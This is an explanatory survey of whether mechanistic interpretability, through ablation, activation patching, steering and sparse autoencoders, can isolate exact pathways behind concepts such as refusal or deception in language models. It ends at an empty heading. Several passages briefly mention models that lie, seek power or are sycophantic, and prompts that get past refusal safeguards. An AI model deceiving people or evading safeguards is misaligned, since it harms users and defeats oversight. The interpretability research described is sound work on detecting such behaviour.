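# Whether mechanistic interpretability can isolate the exact pathways behind abstract concepts and behaviours in language models

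## What it means to isolate a pathway in a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts that produce it. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. Its developers choose the architecture and the training data, but training sets the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. As a result, nobody can find out why a model refuses a request or writes in an anxious tone by looking up a line of code.

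Anyone who has a language model's weights can account for every output as a long series of multiplications and additions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) notes that they can also measure and change every number in that series exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. People still lack a shorter account that they can follow and that is true of the network. Researchers disagree about how exact such an account can be for a concept such as fear or a behaviour such as refusal, partly because a few technical words are used loosely.

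### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each one. That list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which set out this description, calls the stream a communication channel because all the layers exchange information through it and it does no processing itself.

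Each layer makes two additions to the stream. The first comes from a set of attention heads that work side by side. A head moves information, reading from the stream at one token and writing to the stream at another. The second comes from an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on each token separately. The block expands the stream into a longer list of hidden values, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to the stream's size. One hidden value is one neuron. In symbols, the stream after layer *i* is

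rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where aᵢ is the output of the attention heads and mᵢ the output of the MLP block. After the last layer the model turns the stream into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary; the higher the logit, the likelier the token. "Activation" is the general word for the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token, and "component" means an attention head or a whole MLP block.

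*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) explains that because layers only add to the residual stream, a component's output can reach every later component, not just those in the next layer. GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block, for a total of 192 blocks. A route can pass through or skip each block, so there are 2¹⁹² possible routes, more than 10⁵⁷, even before counting separate heads or tokens. Identifying the pathway behind a behaviour means claiming that very few of these routes matter.

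### Features, circuits and pathways

The search for such pathways began with image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), then at OpenAI, made three claims that they labelled speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different models. One of their examples was a neuron that detects cars in the image classifier InceptionV1. It has strong incoming weights from window detectors at the top of its field of view and from wheel detectors at the bottom, so a person can work out from the weights how it detects cars. They also argued that claims about circuits can be falsified, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change.

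A feature is a direction in the activations, or a weighted combination of their entries, that researchers propose represents one concept or function. They don't simply treat each neuron as one concept because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings. Later researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

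A circuit is a small subgraph of a model's parts (components, neurons or features) and their connections that a researcher proposes as producing a behaviour. A pathway is a route through the circuit by which an input leads to that behaviour. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". A circuit can contain more than one pathway. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) traced how a small model makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like *does*". It found one pathway that detects whether the subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verbs in general, and another that carries the same information to the end of the clause.

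The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches: splitting a network into parts and then working out what each part does, and starting with a human concept and looking for parts that match it. The second is the natural way to study something like honesty or fear, but it assumes that the model divides up the world as people do. That assumption can fail even in arithmetic. The review cites a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face using Fourier transforms, a method its investigators understood only afterwards.

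Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote that models might become extremely powerful by 2026 or 2027, and that he considered it unacceptable to deploy them while ignorant of how they work. He wanted something like an MRI scan that could reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, and said Anthropic's goal was interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Such a scan would not have to isolate exact pathways, just as a doctor can find a tumour without a wiring diagram of the brain.

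### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers study cause and effect in a language model by changing something inside it and seeing what happens to the output, because observing activations only shows correlations.

Ablation removes a part's contribution. Zero ablation sets the part's activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Both methods can still put the model into a state it never reaches in normal use, and that unusual state may cause some of the damage. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) adds that mean ablation can remove variation that the model's performance depends on.

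Activation patching replaces the activation of one part of a model with its value from a run on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one activation with its saved value. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every layer shows which layers carry this information.

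The pair of prompts determines what such a map can contain. If the second prompt is the Colosseum sentence in Italian, the same procedure finds the parts of the model that handle the language of the text and misses those that handle the landmark. Choosing a pair is harder for an abstract concept, because the prompts may differ in several ways at once. Requests that a model refuses may differ from requests that it grants in harmfulness, topic and tone, and comparing them will then find parts that deal with any of the three.

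Researchers can also patch in two directions, which can give different results. In denoising, they copy activations from a clean run, where the behaviour occurs, into a corrupted run, where it does not, to find a patch that restores it. In noising, they copy activations the other way, to find a patch that breaks the behaviour. Suppose that a part C responds only when A and B are both active. Restoring A alone does not restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks it, so only noising finds A. If C responds when either A or B is active, corrupting A alone has no effect, because B still works, so only denoising finds A. Real models contain parts that can substitute for each other in this way. In GPT-2, when researchers ablate a head that copies the right name into a sentence like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", backup heads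 copy the name instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this kind of compensation restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

Ordinary patching changes a part of the model and lets the change affect everything downstream. Path patching lets the change reach only one chosen later component, so it tests a single connection. It can distinguish a case in which component A affects the output only through component B from one in which A acts directly and B merely amplifies or cancels its signal. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish these cases, which is necessary for isolating a pathway rather than just listing its parts.

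Steering changes an activation h to h + αv, where v is a feature's direction and α sets the strength. When Anthropic's researchers amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature this way, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit can look convincing on paper and still misdescribe the model, so researchers test it with ablations. They first pick a number that measures the behaviour. For verb agreement this is usually the logit difference: the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. Write m(M) for its average with the full model M, m(∅) for its average with every part ablated, m(C) for its average when only the circuit C is left intact, and m(M∖C) for its average when only the circuit is ablated. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, follow Marks and colleagues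 in using two scores:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Completeness is the share that remains when only the circuit is ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

For example, a model might have to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". If the logit difference between the two words is 4.0 in the intact model and 0.5 with everything ablated, the circuit has 3.5 points to explain. If keeping only the circuit gives a difference of 3.3, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.80. If removing only the circuit gives a difference of 1.2, completeness is (1.2 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.20.

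These scores depend on the measure. Converting the same logits into the probability of "are" versus "is" gives 0.982, 0.622, 0.964 and 0.769. On that scale, the same circuit's faithfulness rises to 0.95 and its completeness worsens to 0.41. A faithfulness of 0.9 in one paper and 0.8 in another may therefore not mean that the first circuit is better.

A good score on one measure does not guarantee a good score on the other. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts. Fourteen circuits reached a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but removing the circuit cut the probability of the target word to a fifth or less for only 11. In the remaining cases, other neurons could evidently support the same word, so the circuit was one of several routes to it. Faithfulness can also go above 1, when the parts outside the circuit on balance suppress the answer. Papers also differ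 on whether a high or low completeness score is good. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a value near 1 is good.

### A scale of claims

People who say they have "found" a concept or mechanism in a model may mean any of the following, listed from the weakest claim to the strongest. Refusal is the example throughout.

1. A researcher can read the concept from the activations. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, predicts whether the model will refuse. The information is there, but the model may make no use of it.

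2. Changing the part changes the behaviour. Steering along some direction makes the model refuse more often. Even this does not prove that the model uses the direction in its ordinary work. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how a direction can mix two unrelated ones, one that tracks the concept but has no effect downstream and another that supplies the effect. Patching along the mixture then alters the output by a route the model does not normally take.

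3. The part is necessary, or sufficient, for the behaviour. It is necessary if refusal fails without it and sufficient if restoring it brings refusal back. Neither implies the other, as the cases of A, B and C show. Removing any large set of parts will do some damage, so Li and Subramani compare a circuit with a random set of the same size and make-up. Their measure of necessity is the accuracy left after removing the random set, minus the accuracy left after removing the circuit, divided by the accuracy of the intact model.

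4. The part is specific to the behaviour. A part that every task needs is necessary for refusal too, but it explains little about refusal. Li and Subramani measure this with a specificity gap: the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit, minus the average it loses when they ablate the circuits of other tasks. If a model loses 60 points on addition without its addition circuit, and 58 points on average without the circuits for other tasks, the gap is 2 points, and the "addition circuit" is hardly about addition.

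5. No other explanation fits as well. Rival circuits that would pass the same tests do not exist, apart from trivial variants such as the same network with two neurons swapped along with their weights. Whether the available evidence can ever leave only one answer in this sense is the problem of identifiability.

Calling a pathway exact means claiming that it is specific to the behaviour and unique, in that no other pathway explains the behaviour equally well.

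### Pearl's three levels of causal question

The scale has a counterpart in the theory of causation, where the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to interpretability. Association concerns whether two things occur together. Intervention concerns what happens to one when somebody changes the other. Counterfactual questions concern a single case that has already happened, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a prompt that got past its safeguards. Evidence from one level does not support claims at a higher one.

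A probe for refusal provides evidence of association. It can show that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes it. Steering and patching provide evidence about interventions. They show that an edit changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the edited part is *the* refusal mechanism or that it will hold up against new ways of tricking the model. A specificity test also provides evidence about interventions, since it compares the effects of several of them.

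Necessity is harder to classify. Heimersheim and Nanda treat noising as a test of it, while Joshi and colleagues count it as a counterfactual claim, which requires a model of what stays fixed while the part changes. A researcher can remove the part and rerun the same prompt, since a transformer computes the same logits every time it gets the same input, but the rerun does not determine what should stay fixed. If refusal survives the loss of a head because backup heads compensate, whether the head was necessary depends on whether the backup heads are treated as free to respond or as held at their original activations.

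Uniqueness does not have its own level. Even an experiment that addresses the right kind of question can be consistent with several answers, which Joshi and colleagues treat as a separate fault, a gap in identification. For example, patching shows that a sufficient circuit exists but does not rule out a second one.

Joshi and colleagues also checked how often published wording claims more than the evidence supports. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, 54 per cent could be read as making a higher-level claim than the method could support. This figure is rough because language models classified the claims, with human oversight, and agreed with one another only moderately. It also depends on how literally one takes a phrase such as "the circuit", which may mean the only circuit or just the one the researchers found. When such conventional phrasing was read less literally, the share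 fell to 47 per cent.

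## How features for concepts are found

Most features that researchers have proposed for abstract concepts in language models come from sparse autoencoders. The argument for training these extra networks instead of reading the model's neurons directly depends on a hypothesis called superposition.

### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, where a dimension is one entry in an activation. This would explain neurons like the one that responds to both cats and cars, because if features outnumber neurons, they cannot each have their own.

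*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example in which the directions for red, green and blue are arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each colour's reading is the dot product of the activation with that colour's arrow, with negative results replaced by zero. With only red present, the reading for red is 1, while the dot products for green and blue are −0.5, so their readings are 0. With red and green present, each has a reading of 0.5, half its true value. With all three present, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0. The scheme therefore works only if the colours seldom occur together.

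Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks on this kind of problem. Each network compressed a list of features f into a shorter list, x = Wf, then estimated the original list as f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When each feature was rarely active, features in the trained networks shared dimensions, in arrangements such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. They warn that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and researchers still dispute how much superposition explains about neurons in language models.

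Two features with overlapping directions interfere only if they are active together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore measure the interference between features i and j as (dᵢ · dⱼ) E[zᵢzⱼ]. Here d is a feature's direction, z is how strongly the feature is active, and E is the average over the data. The first factor depends only on the geometry of the directions, and the second depends on which concepts appear together in text.

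### Inside a sparse autoencoder

If a model stores its features as overlapping directions, a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), might be able to recover them. A researcher runs the model on a large body of text, records the activations at one layer, and trains the SAE on them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design.

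An encoder first turns the activation x into a code z:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights and b is a list of learned offsets. The code is much longer than the activation. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues used a code with 73,728 entries, 32 times the length of the activation. Each entry gives the strength of one feature on that token. Nearly all entries are zero, which makes the code sparse.

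A decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant c:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

The directions d₁ to dₘ are the dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to minimise a loss:

L = E[ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ]

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the strengths in the code, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ makes the code sparser, so it uses fewer features at once, but increases the reconstruction error. Some newer designs drop the second term. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the k largest strengths in the code and sets the rest to zero.

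Researchers usually report accuracy as explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. The loss doesn't measure whether the dictionary matches human concepts or the way later layers use the activation, so people have to check both afterwards.

### How a feature gets its name

A trained SAE's features are numbered but not named. To name one, a researcher looks for what the texts that activate it most have in common. Tens of thousands of features are too many to name by hand, so language models now do most of this work. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of a feature's top texts and asked for a short description. They then gave a second copy of the model the description, 50 texts on which the feature was active and 50 on which it was not, and asked it to tell the two groups apart. The feature's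 score is the share of texts the second copy classified correctly, so guessing would score about 0.5.

The best-known features of this kind date from May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's leading models. Besides the Golden Gate Bridge feature, they reported features for abstract concepts such as deception and sycophancy. The result was striking because earlier work had mostly used very small models.

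A high description score is evidence that a feature is active when the concept is present. This is the weakest kind of claim about a concept, and it still needs testing, because the texts used to name the feature may leave out cases where the concept is present but the feature is inactive.

### Splitting and absorption

A concept that has one feature in a small dictionary may have several in a larger one. In a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found that one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B had separate features for words beginning with a lower-case "l" and words beginning with a capital "L". They do not see this kind of splitting as much of a problem, because people can still recognise the pieces.

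The researchers were more worried about a problem they called absorption. One feature looked like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) was 0.81, which is good for a classifier, yet it was inactive on the word "short". A second feature, which was active on "short" in its various spellings, supplied the first-letter information instead. Its direction pointed only slightly towards "starts with S", but it was about five times as strong on this word as the general feature was elsewhere, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, ablating this second feature no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

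The loss explains why this happens. If "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, representing the word "short" with both at strength 1 gives a penalty of 2λ. An SAE can instead learn a single direction halfway between them and use it at strength √2, which still gives perfect reconstruction but lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ. It must then keep the general "starts with S" feature inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another.

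Researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Abstract concepts seem especially prone to it because they tend to have more specific concepts beneath them. A feature named "deception" could be active on most lies but inactive on forged invoices if another feature had absorbed them. Anyone tracing pathways through the deception feature would then miss the one for forged invoices.

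### Dictionaries of different sizes

Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would converge on a model's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features are complete, meaning that none are missing, and atomic, meaning that they do not break down into simpler ones. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 features.

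To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If reconstruction improved, the new feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. In the dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Templeton and colleagues had already found that a larger dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet included features for particular chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent.

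To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein down into parts that included scientists, famous people, German things and words starting with a capital E. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. However, the second SAE explained only about 55 per cent of the variance in the directions.

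Sparsity could also explain why larger dictionaries contain features for combinations of concepts. A dictionary with three colours and three shapes needs two active features to describe a blue square, while one with a feature for each of the nine combinations needs only one. A larger dictionary can therefore lower the loss by storing "blue square" as a single feature, even if the model handles colour and shape separately. An "Einstein" feature may likewise result more from the size of the dictionary than from how the model represents Einstein.

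### Dictionaries from different seeds

Even with the size fixed, the result depends on the random numbers that set an SAE's starting weights, which researchers call the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds and paired up their features so as to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoders or decoders, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

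Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained with different seeds on one MLP block of the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the others. Some of these had sensible descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. Its closest match in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, was an ill-defined feature for short strings of characters. Such a feature may well track something real, but a researcher who had used a different seed would not have found it.

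Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others. About 52 per cent reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent in at most 5 per cent of them. Removing the unstable features did less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The descriptions of unstable features mostly concerned word fragments, capitals and punctuation, while those of stable features more often concerned phrases, grammar and broader groups of meanings. Features for abstract concepts may therefore be among the more reproducible ones, at least in GPT-2.

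Taken together, the unstable features from one run covered much the same region of the activations as those from another, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. SAEs found the plane reliably but divided it differently each time, so a given feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. If some emotion occupied a plane in this way, each seed might represent it with a different set of features, with no reason to prefer one set to another.

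More training data makes SAE features more stable, up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction after 5 million tokens was fairly close to that of the full run, but only 2 per cent of the features closely matched. At 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 per cent, even after 10 billion tokens.

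### Making dictionaries consistent

Defenders of SAEs argue that much of this instability is avoidable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) pair up the features of two dictionaries and average the pairs' cosine similarities. TopK SAEs scored about 0.80 on language-model activations. A pair with a similarity of 0.6 counts towards this average but would fail Paulo and Belrose's test, so the score does not mean that 80 per cent of the features were shared.

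They also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency. If every activation is an exact sum of at most k features, and no two such sums coincide, then a suitable set of k × C(m, k)² examples is enough to determine a dictionary of m features, up to their order and scale. Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of m. In an artificial test with 16 features, of which 3 were active at a time, TopK SAEs matched the true dictionary with a score of 0.97, against 0.63 for the standard design. But the theorem gives little reason to expect consistency in real models. With 16,384 features and 64 active, the formula gives more than 10³⁶² examples, and nobody knows whether a model's activations are exact sums of features.

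TopK's advantage also reversed on real activations in other studies. Paulo and Belrose found that the standard design with a penalty was more stable across seeds than TopK, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. In GPT-2, the standard design had almost no unstable features, but it explained only 0.83 of the variance, compared with 0.89 for TopK with a similar number of active features.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialised a new SAE with the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it was more stable than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed activations nearly as well. This method addresses differences between runs caused by the random seed, but not absorption, which can recur in every run because it lowers the loss.

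### Random networks and random dictionaries

A feature can be stable and easy to describe without reflecting anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) looked for such features by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, whose weights they had randomised in several ways. They then had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE and test the descriptions.

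In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. The gap was clear in the smallest models and narrowed in the larger ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each word received a new random starting list of numbers every time it appeared. A plausible explanation is that text is already sparse, since any particular word is rare, and that random weights preserve this sparsity. An SAE could then find a feature for the word "river" even in an untrained network.

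In random networks, features were mostly active on one or a few words, whereas in the later layers of trained networks they covered a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a good average description score does not show that SAEs have found learned features, not that SAEs fail to find them. Stability across seeds is a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although many features still had high description scores.

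Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the model. They began with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

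Real models have no list of true features to compare with, so researchers trained SAEs with some parts held at or near their random starting values. In one version, the directions in the dictionary stayed fixed. In another, called soft-frozen, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. A third version froze the encoder.

The soft-frozen SAEs came close to fully trained ones. On Gemma-2-2B, their descriptions scored 0.88 on average against 0.90, and their explained variance was 0.79 against 0.85 in one comparison. They did equally well on a test of editing facts by changing features. These results are weaker evidence than they sound, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves 36 per cent of a direction's squared length free to change, and in an activation with 2,304 entries that leaves room for a lot of learning.

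The fully frozen versions are therefore the more informative comparison, and they did worse on most measures. With a frozen dictionary, explained variance fell to 0.58. But when the researchers picked the single feature that best tracked a given concept, such as a profession or the sentiment of a review, the frozen dictionary reached an accuracy of 0.70, the same as the fully trained one. Among tens of thousands of features, some will track a given concept by luck. So finding one that tracks deception is poor evidence that the SAE learned a deception feature, unless the researcher also reports how well the best feature from an equally large random set tracks it.

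### Explanations as estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" spots in its brain, because they had run many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar weakness. In its example, a language model with random weights processed 300 film reviews. Uncorrected correlations between the model's activations and the reviews' sentiment were statistically significant, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

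Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher would state which questions about the model the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure error. The best explanation e is then the one that minimises

L(e) = E[ D(q, Sₑ(q)) ]

where q stands for the model's true answer to a question, Sₑ(q) for the answer that the explanation predicts, D for the error between them, and E for the average over the chosen questions.

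A "deception feature" could mislead in several ways. The estimate may be noisy, so that a different random seed gives a different feature. The method may allow only bad explanations, for instance if it looks for a single direction and no single direction captures deception. Several incompatible dictionaries may fit the data equally well. Finally, the measurement may be sound but the claim too strong, as when someone treats a feature that is active on lies as proof that the model computes whether it is lying. More data and corrections for chance help with noise, and comparisons with random networks expose many overstated claims, but neither helps researchers choose between dictionaries that fit equally well.

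They recommend reporting uncertainty and comparing every result with what the same method finds in a system without the mechanism. This can take little work. Twenty comparisons are enough for a p-value just below 0.05, and researchers can make some of them without retraining, by shuffling labels or randomly rotating the activations. They exempt exploratory work, which seems right because nobody could check every hunch this way. But the comparison is reasonable to ask for once a paper names a feature and builds a pathway on it.

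### Whether features form a dictionary at all

All of this work assumes that a correct dictionary exists, which some interpretability researchers doubt. Even if each feature a model uses is a single number that can be read along a fixed direction, the model's activations might not be the sum of those features.

They illustrate this with a model that represents a thousand animals in 50 dimensions, one for each attribute, such as size or furriness. "Elephant" is a particular mixture of attributes. Some parts of the model read the elephant direction to retrieve facts about elephants. Others read the size direction, which also represents the size of houses and economies. The model uses both kinds of feature, but the animal features alone add up to the whole activation, as do the attribute features, so a sum that includes both counts everything twice.

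A circuit that reads "size" appears to have a thousand small connections if the dictionary consists of animals, and a circuit that reads "elephant" appears to have 50 if the dictionary consists of attributes. An SAE could hold all 1,050 directions by giving each one half its strength, but the values it assigns them would then differ from those the model's circuits read, and both circuits would look complicated.

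Describing such a model in terms of attributes would hide the circuits that respond to the elephant combination in particular, much as describing it in terms of neurons does. These circuits would exist even if one treats the attributes as the real units and the animals as just common combinations of them, on the grounds that the model could not represent an elephant apart from its usual attributes.

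Another reply is that a dictionary can be informative even if its features don't match the model's own units. If an SAE finds "red square" and "red circle" where the model uses "red", a researcher can still see that the model represents redness, and can add up the effects of the two features to find the effect of red. Paulo and Belrose similarly treat SAEs as a useful way to divide up activations, and Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task. This is a good defence of using SAEs to find which concepts a model represents, but a weaker defence of using them to isolate a pathway, because the researcher must know which features to add together, and that depends on what the later layers use.

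## Whether a feature that tracks a concept also drives behaviour

Researchers usually choose a feature by observing when it is active, then use it to intervene on the model. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which this picks the wrong feature. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method called FDFI had selected 39 SAE features whose activity helped predict the model's output on questions of this kind. Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked highest raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much.

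The feature ranked 23rd had therefore been lowering the probability of the correct answer, which its rank did not show. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that favoured cases where their own method did better, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. On similar prompts about Lebanon and Italy, ablating the same feature raised the probability of the correct answer by only 0.014 and 0.007.

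### What activation data leave open

Correlations, probes and differences between averages all rely on a model's activations on some prompts and the corresponding outputs. Guo and colleagues prove that such data do not, in general, determine what an intervention will do.

Suppose an activation has two entries, x and y, and y is 0 on every prompt that anyone has tried. On those prompts, a model whose output is x behaves exactly like one whose output is x + 5y, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the two. But if a researcher adds 1 to y, the first model's output stays the same and the second's rises by 5.

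The same problem arises whenever an edit moves the activations, on average, in a direction along which the observed activations never differ. The data then cannot determine the size or sign of the edit's effect. Steering can easily move activations in such a direction. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, whose activations can differ in at most ten independent directions out of thousands. Typically, more than 99.9 per cent of a steering edit's length lay outside those ten directions. Larger groups would cover more directions, so this figure applies to their experiments and not to language in general.

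The proof limits what people can learn by observation, but anyone who has the weights can do more than observe. They can compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each entry of the activation changes. Guo and colleagues use it to define an attribution score:

α = E[ Δ · ∇F ]

Here Δ is the edit, F is the output (the log-probability of the correct answer), ∇F is its gradient, and E is the average over prompts. One backward pass per prompt, the same calculation developers use in training, gives the gradient for every feature at that layer.

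### Why correlation and intervention disagree

A correlation can also be turned into a prediction about an edit. The researcher fits a straight line relating the output to the feature's activity, then multiplies its slope by the average size of the edit. If ρ is the change that this regression predicts, then

ρ − α = s + c − e

where s, c and e are separate sources of disagreement. Guo and colleagues give a small example of each.

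The term s, called the Stein residual, arises when the output is not a linear function of the activation. Suppose the activation x is either −1 or 1 and the output is x³. The regression line through those two points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both. A small change in x therefore has three times the effect the regression predicts.

The omitted-variable term, c, arises when a feature is active together with something else that actually affects the output. Suppose two entries of an activation are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. Regressing the output on the first entry gives a slope of 1, but changing that entry alone has no effect. Splitting and absorption can cause this problem because they spread one concept over several features whose activity is related.

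The last term, e, is the covariance between the edit and the gradient. Ablation removes more on prompts where a feature is strong, and the model may also be more sensitive to the feature on those prompts. Suppose x is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, and the output is x²/4. Ablation changes x by 0 on the first half and by −2 on the second, where the slope is 1, so the average attribution score is −1. The regression slope is 0.5 and the average edit is −1, so the regression predicts −0.5.

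In this last example, the regression gives the correct effect for the full ablation, which lowers the output by 0 in one case and by 1 in the other. The gradient overestimates the effect because the slope shrinks as x falls. An attribution score is exact for a small edit but may be badly wrong for a large one.

### How well gradients predict interventions

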